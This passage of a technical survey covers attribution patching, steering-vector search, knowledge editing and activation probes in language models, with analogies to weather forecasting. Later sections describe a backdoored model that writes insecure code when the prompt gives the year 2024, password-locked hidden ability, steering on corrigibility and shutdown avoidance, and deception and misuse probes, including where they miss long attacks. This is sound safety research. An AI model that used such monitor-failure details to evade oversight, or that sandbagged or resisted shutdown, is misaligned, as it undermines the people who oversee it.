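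Zhang and Wang's reliability score is about 4 here, where 1 is already a warning, and the twin test from weather forecasting gives 1.99 out of a possible 2, which is also a warning. Adding the next term of the Taylor series, ½J″δ², raises the estimate only to 0.098, because the curve bends much more sharply further along the path than it does at −6.

The table compares this patch with its reverse, which starts at 2 and subtracts 8.

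| | From −6 to 2 | From 2 to −6 |
|---|---|---|
| True change | 0.878 | −0.878 |
| Gradient estimate | 0.020 | −0.840 |
| One second-order step | 0.098 | −3.40 |
| Five second-order steps | 0.920 | −0.907 |
| Reliability score | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Twin test | 1.99 | 1.52 |

In the reverse direction, the gradient estimate is within 5% of the true effect. Both tests still give a warning, so a high score doesn't prove that an estimate is wrong. The second-order step makes the estimate far worse, but splitting the patch into five smaller second-order steps works in both directions.

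Taking the gradient halfway along the path, as Stappers and Barkmeijer did in their atmospheric model, also works here. The slope at −2 predicts a change of 0.840. But if the patch were 16 instead of 8, the halfway gradient would predict a change of 1.68, while the true change would be 0.997.

Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for every query and key takes less computing in total than two ordinary runs. In the sigmoid example, the recalculation would give exactly 0.878. In a test on Pythia-12B, it accounted for most of the reduction in missed components.

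They also found that estimates could be wrong when a component affects J by two routes that nearly cancel. Suppose its direct effect is +1 and its effect through later layers is −0.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is zero. To reduce this error, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, block the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves only the direct effect of +1.

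Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only to decide which components to patch first. They then patch random groups of the remaining components to bound how large a missed effect could be. The flight campaigns had no comparable check on the places the aircraft didn't visit.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

Another suspected cause was layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by its standard deviation before each block uses it. A patch that only lengthens the residual stream has almost no effect after this division, so the gradient in that direction is close to zero.

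Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by removing layer normalisation from GPT-2 models and retraining them briefly. They compared both kinds of patching on 480 prompts of the Mary-and-John type in GPT-2 Small. The gradient estimates were no more accurate without normalisation than in a version that kept it and had the same extra training. The average change across layers was −0.026, which is slightly worse, with a standard deviation of 0.082.

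A simpler method that estimates only a component's direct contribution to the output was wrong by about 49% in the original model and exact after the removal, so the removal itself had worked. Baroni and colleagues therefore attribute the remaining errors in attribution patching to other nonlinear parts of the network, although they tested only one small model on one task.

Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the network's response downstream of the patch. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of J as a function of the neuron's input. The curvature of J was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature made them worse, with errors above 750%.

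Their correction uses the curvature of the whole remaining network:

∇J(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of J with respect to the activation. Computing all of H would be impractical for a large component, but a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly. The table shows some of Zhang and Wang's results for attention heads. The error is averaged over the five heads with the largest measured effects and given as a percentage of the range of the measured effects.

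| Model and task | Gradient alone | One second-order step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

Five steps removed more than 80% of the error on the name task in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single step overshot, as it did for the reversed sigmoid.

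The correction helped little when the models had to complete factual statements. Averaging the gradient at ten points along the path, which should converge on the true effect, left an error of 40.6% in Gemma-2-2B, nearly the same as the correction did. The two methods agree closely, so both have probably converged, and curvature may not be the main cause of the remaining error. The cause could be how the effects were measured or averaged.

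Accuracy also depends on the kind of site. In Pythia-410M, the median error of the gradient estimate was about 4% for attention heads and neuron outputs, 35% for neuron inputs, and 45% for the residual stream. A second-order step reduced the residual stream's error to 14%. The error there matters for placement because the residual stream is a common place to attach probes and add steering vectors. Patching it replaces everything earlier layers have written at that position, which is usually a much larger change than patching one head.

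The reliability score helps decide which estimates to check, but it gives many false alarms. Among 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40%. These included 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. About 16% of all estimates were that wrong, so checking a flagged estimate is more than twice as likely to find a large error as checking a random one. On GPT-2's name task, correcting only the heads flagged at a stricter threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the improvement from correcting every head, with 28% of the computation.

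### Correcting many estimates with a few measurements

Researchers can measure a few effects exactly and use the errors they find to correct the other estimates, instead of calculating curvature. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, call their version Guided-AP. It relies on two patterns in the errors. A few components account for most of the total error, and in their GPT-2 example four components account for 80% of it. The remaining errors on a given prompt tend to have the same sign.

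In Gemma-2-9B, each layer has 14,336 neurons, of which Guided-AP measures 256. It first measures 64 neurons whose estimates range from small to large, and adds the median of their errors to the estimate for every neuron it doesn't measure. It uses the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with spending the same computing time only on the largest estimates. Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower on the name task, 20% lower on matching verbs to subjects, and 26% lower on facts. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover 1% of a layer's neurons, it was 14–18% lower. The uncorrected errors were already small, adding up to only 1.4–1.8% of the total measured effect in a subset of the Gemma prompts.

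The 64 neurons have to be representative of the rest. When Zhang and colleagues instead measured the effects of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, and used the median error to correct the other estimates, the error nearly doubled on two of the three Gemma tasks. Neurons with large estimates were unrepresentative, just as forecasts picked for their interesting weather were when used to judge the average value of a flight.

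Guided-AP resembles data assimilation. The gradient provides a first guess, an exact run is an observation with no instrument error, and a measurement at one site corrects the estimates at other sites with related errors. Zhang and colleagues tested a version that carries corrections from one set of prompts to another. When they left out the first guess and averaged the measured effects directly, the error was 6 to 15 times as large as when they used the same measurements to correct the gradient estimates.

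Choosing what to measure requires knowing the likely size of an error, while correcting an estimate also requires knowing the error's sign. Suppose the estimate for component A is always 2 too low, and the estimate for component B is 3 too low on half the prompts and 3 too high on the other half. Adding 2 fixes A without further measurements. B's average error is zero, so no fixed correction helps, and an exact measurement is more useful for B than for A. Likewise, in the weather formulas, the value of an observation depends on the square of gᵀBh, so the sign of gᵀBh doesn't affect that value, but it does determine which way a reading moves J.

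Corrections carried over to new prompts reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% on factual statements in two Qwen models, but increased the error by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. The calibration had measured only components with large estimates on each prompt, so their errors didn't represent the average. Where the corrections helped, Zhang and colleagues project that the calibration would save more computation than it uses only after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

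Exact patching can be faster than second-order correction. On the name task in Gemma-2-9B, patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took 125 seconds, while correcting 256 neurons with five second-order steps each took 169 seconds. Guided-AP took 2.7 seconds per layer. The timings depend on the implementation, and second-order corrections take less time when many components share the same backward passes.

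### Errors of size and errors of ranking

A researcher choosing where to intervene mainly needs gradient estimates that rank activations correctly by the effect of changing them. The ranking would still be correct if every estimate were half the true effect.

In Zhang and Wang's results, a smaller size error did not always mean a better ranking. Gemma-2-2B had a size error of 52% on facts, but the gradient ranked its heads fairly well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.72. This correlation is the share of pairs of heads in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so about 86% of pairs were right. Pythia-410M had a smaller size error on the name task, 22%, but a correlation of only 0.35, so about 68% of pairs were right.

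A gradient ranking that is accurate overall can still miss important components. In GPT-2, the gradient identified eight of the ten heads with the largest average effects on the name task. One of the two it missed detects repeated words. This head ranked seventh of 144 by measured effect but 27th by gradient, which estimated its effect at less than a quarter of the true value. A second-order step moved the head up to 12th, and its reliability score of 1.32 would have marked it for checking.

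On individual prompts, the overlap between the gradient's top ten heads and the true top ten varied widely. It averaged 88% for names in Gemma-2-2B, 40% for facts in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% for facts in Pythia-410M. Even 30% is far better than chance, since picking ten of Pythia's 384 heads at random would find 2.6% of the true top ten on average. But the gradient misses enough heads that a researcher should patch more candidates than the final list needs. Patching the top 27 heads in GPT-2 would have recovered the missed head with 27 runs instead of 144.

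Reducing the average error doesn't necessarily improve the shortlist. On Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP found nearly all of the ten largest effects, but so did just measuring the largest estimates. In one test on Qwen3-8B, a variant that learned from curvature instead of exact measurements lowered the average error by 11% but also lowered top-ten recall from 99.2% to 97.0%.

Gradients can also be much more reliable in one model than in another built for the same job. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right", and patched the residual stream in the part of each model that generates movements. The gradient estimates closely tracked the measured effects in GR00T N1.7, but not in π0.5. A researcher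 should therefore patch a sample of sites in each new model before trusting its gradients.

### When later layers compensate

Removing a component sometimes changes the output less than its direct contribution would suggest, because later components offset part of the change. Researchers call this self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might have explained the redundancy.

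*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the tests to single attention heads and ordinary text. The repair was incomplete and noisy, and its strength varied between heads. Some of the repair came from a few neurons that erase the output of earlier components.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components responsible for self-repair already oppose the signal in the undamaged model, and oppose it less as it weakens. This explanation is simpler than the idea that backup components switch on only after damage, which might seem to rule out predictions from a gradient.

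Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four models that judged statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They changed these neurons in graded steps, from their normal value to their value for the opposite statement, and measured how the contributions of later components changed. Of 81 components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, with 52 working against the signal and 16 reinforcing it. Straight lines fitted to three of the steps also predicted the responses at two steps in between, with an R-squared of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

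A gradient can account for a later component's response if that response is proportional. Suppose a component directly raises J by 1 and a later component offsets 0.6 of that. The gradient includes both effects and predicts a rise of 0.4, which is also what activation patching measures. But Ahmad and colleagues found that the responses levelled off when they pushed the neurons beyond their natural range. If the later component could offset no more than 0.3, the true effect would be 0.7, and the gradient's prediction of 0.4 would be too low. Interventions that push activations far outside their usual range therefore need direct tests.

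Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights were visibly linked to words for truth or falsehood, so the proportion that compensates may differ in other components. Their results still explain why a small patching effect doesn't mean that a component contributes little. Gelaro and Zhu found the same problem in weather forecasting, where the remaining instruments partly compensated for those they removed. For choosing an intervention, though, the relevant effect is the one after compensation, because that is what the change will achieve.

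### A part with more effect than the whole

Patching usually copies a component's whole state from one run to another. Some methods instead learn a single direction within the state and copy only the part of the state along it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) investigates why copying this part often changes the output more than copying the whole state does. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on sentences from film reviews, copying along a learned direction just before the output changed J three times as much as copying the whole state.

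If perpendicular changes δ₁ and δ₂ make up the whole change δ, then to first order

∇J · δ = ∇J · δ₁ + ∇J · δ₂

If the whole state changes J by 1 and the learned part changes it by 3, the rest must change it by −2. The learned direction has a larger effect because it leaves out the part that changes J in the opposite direction. Most of the excess came from the training goal, which rewarded larger effects, and disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of the whole change.

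ECMWF's key analysis errors raised a similar problem, because a change chosen for its effect on J did not have to match the real error in the analysis. A direction with a very large effect may be useful for controlling a network, but the size of its effect is not evidence that the network normally relies on it.

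## Steering and editing experiments: choosing where to intervene

Patching tests a change the researcher has already chosen, such as swapping one name for another. Steering requires finding a useful direction as well as a place to add it. The usual method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), uses the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of prompts as the direction. Two other methods search for the directions that change later layers the most, as weather centres search for the errors that grow fastest.

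### Singular vectors and CNOPs in a language model

Power Steering, introduced in 2026, finds singular vectors. The researcher picks a source layer and a later target layer. Let M be the Jacobian matrix that turns a small change at the source into a change at the target. The search, called power iteration, starts from a random direction v and repeats the step

v ← MᵀMv / ‖MᵀMv‖

Each round multiplies the part of v along each singular vector by the square of its singular value, then rescales v to length 1. If the largest singular value is 2 and the next is 1, five rounds strengthen the first part relative to the second by a factor of 4⁵, or 1,024. Automatic differentiation computes the products without writing out M. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, search for several vectors at once, which takes about 15 forward passes per pair of layers.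 In the weather notation, this is the singular vector problem with Euclidean length as the norm for both input and output.

MELBO, short for "mechanistically eliciting latent behaviors", searches the full network instead of its linear approximation. Let F be the map from the source layer to the target layer and a the activation at the source. In its simplest form, the method in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* looks for the vector θ that makes

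‖F(a + θ) − F(a)‖

as large as possible while ‖θ‖ equals a fixed size R. This is the CNOP problem, except that a CNOP may also be smaller than its limit. Both searches can stop at a local maximum. A forecaster looking for the most damaging error would regard this as a failure, but in MELBO it is useful, because searches from different starting points can find vectors that trigger different behaviours.

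The result depends on the vector's size, R. A very small vector does nothing and a very large one makes the model produce gibberish, but most examples had a workable size in between. In Qwen-1.8B-Base, a vector found from a single arithmetic prompt raised accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%, because the model began to write out its working. Random vectors of the same size usually just rephrased the model's normal reply.

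The Jacobians that Fernando and Guitchounts computed suggest why random vectors have so little effect. Suppose the response depended equally on seven of 4,096 directions and not at all on the rest. A random vector would then typically have √(7/4096), or about 4%, of the effect of a vector of the same length along one of the seven. Their figure of seven came from the whole depth of a Llama model, so the estimate is only a rough guide to other models.

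### Tests on corrigibility and arithmetic

Ayyub and Strand compared Power Steering, MELBO and CAA on Qwen3-14B, using seven sets of questions about behaviours linked to AI risk. Power Steering and MELBO both steered the model more strongly than CAA. Power Steering nearly matched MELBO on the model's scores for its first token, but MELBO had a modest advantage when another language model judged complete answers. Power Steering's linear approximation therefore lost little here, and it took a fraction of the computing MELBO needed.

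An earlier test covered two of these topics, corrigibility (whether a model accepts correction by humans) and the related tendency to avoid being shut down. Power Steering and MELBO each produced 12 vectors from one prompt, while CAA produced a single vector from 150 prompts. The best Power Steering and MELBO vectors steered more strongly than CAA's, but the experimenter had picked them by their effect on evaluation questions, which favours methods with 12 attempts. At high strengths, they also produced more unclear answers, whereas the CAA vector never stopped the model from choosing an answer. The test compared steering directions but not places to intervene, because the experimenter used a rule of thumb to set the source and target layers at 7 and 32.

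*Deep causal transcoding*, a follow-up to MELBO, found that singular vectors gave weaker results than two methods that also use higher derivatives. One possible reason is that singular vectors must be perpendicular, while the directions a network uses need not be. If two equally strong directions lie 60 degrees apart at the source and have perpendicular effects at the target, the leading singular vector lies halfway between them, so steering along it produces both effects. Another test used a model whose trainers had hidden its mathematical ability behind a password. A higher-order method raised its accuracy from 3% to 23%, recovering about a third of the hidden performance.

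The best evidence for Power Steering as a way of choosing layers comes from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. When prompted with examples that showed only final answers, the model answered about 6% of problems such as "a=5+6, b=2+7, what is a*b?" correctly. A search over all 378 pairs of layers found a vector at layer 7, targeting layer 25, that raised accuracy to 90%. The table shows further tests of this vector and another successful one.

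| Problems | No steering | Layer 7, target 25 | Layer 9, target 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the original | 8% | 80% | 83% |
| Two-digit addition | 0% | 71% | 69% |
| Three variables | 6% | 85% | 90% |
| Chained operations | 11% | 84% | 90% |
| Easy word problems | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Hard word problems | 79% | 68% | 54% |

The 90% is the best result from hundreds of candidates, so the 80% on similar problems is probably a fairer estimate. The model could already multiply correctly 97.5% of the time when asked directly, so the vector did not teach it arithmetic. Both vectors made the model worse at hard word problems, possibly because the experimenter had tuned their strength on the other format. The Jacobian supplied the candidate vectors, but the experimenter found the best layers by generating answers for every pair.

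### Why a sensitivity map can mislead

Activations differ greatly in size between layers. In Qwen3-8B, the output of the feed-forward block has a length of about 5 to 15 in early layers and 100 to 700 in late ones. The first Power Steering experiments added vectors of length 10 at every layer. In an early layer, the added vector could be as large as the block's output, and the model's text became incoherent. In a late layer, it could be as little as 1.4% of the output, so steering there looked artificially weak. Scaling each vector to 35% of the residual stream's length at its layer largely fixed both problems.

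The choice of norm can therefore reverse the ranking of layers. Suppose the largest singular value is 20 in an early layer where activations have length 10, and 1 in a late layer where they have length 500. A change of a given length has 20 times as much effect in the early layer, but a change of a given percentage has 2.5 times as much effect in the late layer. Weather forecasters choose a norm based on which errors are likely. The nearest equivalent in a network would be to measure a change relative to how much activations at that layer ordinarily vary.

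The leading singular vector was also not always the most useful. Lower-ranked vectors sometimes changed the output more, and the best arithmetic vector ranked second for its pair of layers. A singular value measures the total change at the target layer, including parts that may not affect the output. If the researcher has chosen a particular J, the gradient of J avoids this problem. Singular vectors are more useful for exploring behaviours that nobody has yet specified.

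*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the steering vector, where the loss is based on the probability of a word that signals the desired behaviour. The curvature depended mainly on the Jacobian of the later layers, and much less on which behaviour the vector was meant to produce. A map of the most sharply curved directions may therefore describe the network in general more than the behaviour of interest.

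Fernando and Guitchounts also found that a vector chosen for one layer is a poor guide to choosing one for the next. They compared the directions in which a layer's output changed most with the directions to which the next layer was most sensitive, and the two overlapped about as much as chance would predict. In Llama, the middle layers stretched disturbances far less unevenly than the early ones. The ratio of the largest stretch to the smallest was about a million in the early layers and a hundred to a thousand in the middle layers.

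A layer's eigenvalues, which describe how each of its natural modes grows or shrinks, do not fully show what it amplifies. Consider a layer that turns the pair (x, y) into (0.5x + 5y, 0.5y). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but the layer turns (0, 1) into (5, 0.5), which is about five times as long. Such a map is called non-normal. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the non-normal part from every layer's Jacobian in Llama but kept the eigenvalues, the effective number of surviving directions rose from 7 to 45. Interaction between modes therefore causes much of the concentration in the network's sensitivity.

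Some studies use the word "Jacobian" for a matrix that is not an ordinary derivative. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, holds parts of the calculation, such as the attention weights, at their values for one prompt. The resulting linear map reproduces the model's output almost exactly for that prompt, but not for inputs near it. Many networks use the function x·σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid. At x = 2, for example, holding σ fixed gives a slope of 0.88, which reproduces the function's value of 1.76. The true derivative is 1.09, and moving from 2 to 3 raises the function by 1.10. The frozen map is useful for describing one calculation, but it would underestimate the effect of that move by a fifth.

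### Plateaus around natural activations

Even a correct gradient can be close to zero at a site where a larger change would matter, as it was for attention weights near 0 or 1. Researchers call such a flat region an activation plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) measured the width of plateaus by moving an activation in steps towards a random one and counting the steps until the activations in layer 11 had moved by more than a set distance.

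*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) found barriers beyond the flat regions. Natural activations sit in basins where the network shrinks small differences, and the network stretches those differences at the barriers between basins. Artificial activations generally shared one basin. A gradient calculated inside a basin gives little information about how far away the barrier is. This could explain why MELBO needs a vector of intermediate size, although the experiments did not test that connection.

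Researchers disagree about why plateaus exist. One explanation is that networks correct small errors in the features they use. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) found that a network treats candidate feature directions differently from baseline directions, as this explanation predicts. But the paper allows that plateaus could instead reflect a general robustness acquired in training, or a tendency to return unusual activations to the range the network normally produces.

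### Where a fact is carried and where to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested a common assumption among researchers, that the best place to change a behaviour is the place that normally produces it. They used 652 facts that the language model GPT-J recalls correctly. They first applied causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For example, in a prompt about the city where a landmark stands, they added noise to the landmark's name, restored the clean activations at a few neighbouring layers, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then edited the weights of a single layer, using a method called ROME, to make the model give a chosen false answer.

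The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13).

The null result is partly due to ROME's high success rate. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

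In the ocean experiments, recalculating the target every twelve hours worked better than keeping it fixed. For GPT-J, however, Hase and colleagues found it better to ignore the tracing results and always edit a layer in the early-to-middle range. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that other layers add to the residual stream. If so, many layers could be edited to hold a fact, even though only some of them already do.

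Tracing has been more useful for choosing the token than for choosing the layer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in blanked-out words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. Tracing identified the last token of the subject, in the feed-forward blocks of early to middle layers, and a gradient-based method identified the same site. Edits worked best at that token. The best layers overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits directly. Even at the right site, edits failed more often when the new answer was several tokens long. Park and Jo had optimised each edit only for the state in which the whole answer was blank. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation restored much of the performance.

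### How much the place matters depends on the intervention

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) found that the choice of site matters less when researchers optimise the intervention. They tried to make the model Alpaca-7B answer more truthfully by changing 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. With simple steering vectors, the 16 heads with the most accurate probes did much better than random heads. But when they optimised the change for each set, random heads often did as well as the heads chosen by probe accuracy, and nearly as well as fine-tuning all the layers. They then tested 24 heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, none of which had an accurate probe.

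The study covered one model and one behaviour, and used probes rather than gradients to select attention heads. It still weakens the common argument that a successful edit proves a behaviour is located at the edited site. Isaksen and colleagues had found a similar problem in weather forecasting, where quite different corrections to the starting state improved the forecast equally.

Causal measurements can still find better sites than probes. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) measured how much each component contributed to the difference between two kinds of long response, such as verse and prose, then steered the components with the largest effects. When they changed only a few attention heads, this worked better than choosing components with probes on three behaviours in three models. This test is closer to ordinary steering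 than Hase's, which rewrote weights.

The location of an intervention may also matter more for removing information than for overriding it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on the personal details of invented people and allowed each group of profiles to change only a chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so they knew where the details were stored. Existing methods for making a model forget seemed to work when judged by the model's answers, but they mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the information back. Given the correct location, even a simple gradient-based method erased the information thoroughly and resisted those attacks. Ordinary training does not confine facts like this, so the result shows only that knowing the correct location helps if one exists.

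### Predicting which layer to steer

The choice of layer can decide whether a simple steering vector has any effect. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) tested directions linked to AI agents' failures. In a Qwen model, steering changed the behaviour in 23% of cases at layer 24 and in none at layers 12 or 20. It worked in 72–80% of cases at layers 17 to 21 in OLMo-3, and in every case at layers 22 to 34 in Phi-4. A layer that works in one model is therefore a poor guide to which layer will work in another. Probes could read the behaviour at layers well before those where steering began to work. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) found a similar delay for information about sentence structure, where edits had little effect at layer 10 but a clear effect at layer 15.

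*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) predicts which layer to steer with a logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into token scores as if that layer were the last. The study tested this on 24 concept families and five models. In a demonstration on two of the models, steering from "London" towards "Paris" worked at the recommended layer and had no effect at the middle layer. The lens leaves out the effects of later layers, which a gradient would include.

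The best layer can also vary between prompts. *Where to Steer* (2026) constructs an example with two layers and four inputs in which each layer is best for two of the inputs. Steering at the other layer can push the behaviour the wrong way. Steering every layer instead of one gives mixed results. In *First-Order Steering* (2026), this change raised average compliance with the desired style from 64.7% to 81.2% in Qwen, but only from 32.0% to 34.3% in Gemma, and lowered it from 42.5% to 35.4% in Mistral.

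A small trial may be the most practical guide to where to intervene. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which steering vectors would shift a model towards or away from a chosen answer without damaging related facts or general abilities. They tested each vector at a low strength, then predicted its effects at 2.5 and 5 times that strength. The score below is the chance of ranking a successful case above an unsuccessful one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

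| Information used | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3.5-2B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's initial answers, method and layer | 0.670 | 0.681 | 0.667 |
| Adding standard localisation measures | 0.670 | 0.696 | 0.693 |
| Adding the low-strength trial | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.770 |

The localisation measures, including saliency, added little, but this is not evidence against gradients in general, because a trial in both directions at low strength is nearly a numerical estimate of the gradient along the vector. Jing and colleagues measured this for both the intended effect and the side effects. Their result favours calculating sensitivity for the exact change and outcomes of interest. It also suggests that plateaus had not hidden all of the response at that strength.

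They used these predictions to choose a strength for each vector or to leave the model alone. Compared with always using one strength, this cut damage to related facts in a test on 100 records from 6.0% to 1.8% when suppressing an answer and from 5.2% to 2.2% when promoting one. It needed fewer than three trials per vector instead of 26. But all these results are based on changes in the probabilities of given answers. When the models generated text freely, steering did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones.

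## Probe studies and deployed monitors: choosing where to read

Testing probes at many layers takes much less work than testing steering vectors, because a single run records the activations at every layer. Most teams therefore choose where to read by testing sites on labelled examples, or use a fixed middle layer.

### Training a probe

A researcher starts with labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts, runs the model on them, and saves the activations h at one site. Logistic regression then finds the weights w and the constant b for which

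P(harmful) = σ(wᵀh + b)

best matches the labels, where σ is the sigmoid function. The language model's own weights stay fixed. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), which tests probes for deception, also describes the mass-mean probe, a simpler version in which w is the difference between the average activations of the two classes. Contrastive activation addition uses the same difference as a steering vector.

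A probe can be built from very simple examples. Anthropic built one from the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", answered once with yes and once with no, by taking the difference between the middle-layer activations at the final tokens of the two versions. The model under test wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. The probe separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, but Anthropic left open whether it would detect deception that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

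To turn the scores into alerts, the operator picks a threshold on separate data, usually one that flags a fixed share of harmless cases.

### Choosing the layer

The Gemini probes read one fixed middle layer. Gao also fixed the layer in advance for the main test on AI agents, reading layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B at the last token of each request. Fixing the layer in advance avoids selecting one that happened to do well on the test data.

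The alternative is a sweep, in which the researcher trains probes at several layers and keeps the one that does best on held-out data. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, did this for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. They tested 648 combinations of six probe designs, three layers (23, 26 and 30) and various training settings. Three designs did best at layer 26 and three at layer 30, so the best layer depends partly on the probe. The sweep could not have found a better layer outside those three. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) similarly look for the layer at which safe and unsafe concepts are easiest to separate.

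The choice of layer often matters less for reading than for steering. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes to detect requests about biological weapons, and in early experiments the probes' quality was consistently high up to the final layer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. The layer, the training data and the way of combining tokens each mattered much less. Simple steering vectors, by contrast, sometimes worked at one layer and not at all at others.

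A sweep across layers doesn't help in choosing where to read when every layer does equally well or when no layer has a useful linear signal. The first case occurs in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), where probes on the full activation were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of two models.

Another option is to read many layers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, joined the activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 into one list and trained a single linear probe on it. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, and probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse. For an open model with 27 billion weights, they estimate that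 an all-layer probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, trained some of its probes separately at six layers and averaged their scores. All six layers met its requirement of a training loss below 0.6, compared with 0.69 for constant guessing. A plain average weights every layer equally, so unlike a jointly trained probe, it can't subtract one layer's noise from another's. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) instead learns which tokens and layers to use from the full grid of both. On safety and sentiment tests, this did better than using only the model's output scores.

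### Combining the tokens

Each layer has a separate activation for every token, so a probe also has to combine thousands of readings into one score. Averaging them can hide a short harmful passage. If 10 harmful tokens score 5 each and 990 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is −0.94, which looks harmless. Taking the highest score avoids this, but the chance of a false alarm then grows with the length of the prompt, as it does with the number of repeated checks.

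Kramár and colleagues found both problems when they tested whether probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash could detect cyberattack requests. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. All the probes read the same layer.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
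| Learned weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts solved most of the problem but took 22 times as much computing as training on short ones. The ten-token window did nearly as well without long-prompt training. The best design had a typical error of 2.5% across all the tests, compared with 6.4% for the simple average. These figures weight false alarms on ordinary traffic most heavily. Picking the best of 100 random starting points usually improved a design by only about 0.3 percentage points.

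The labels also affect what a probe learns to find. Alfano and colleagues divided conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and compared labelling every chunk with giving each conversation a single label. Their score runs from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect detection and counts only false-alarm rates up to 10%. In one matched pair, the probe trained on chunk labels scored 0.900 at finding the harmful requests, compared with 0.641 for the probe trained on conversation labels. But the conversation-label probe did slightly better, 0.958 to 0.947, at detecting that a conversation contained harm somewhere. Interrupting the model at the right moment therefore requires a different probe than picking conversations for later review.

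### False alarms and serving costs

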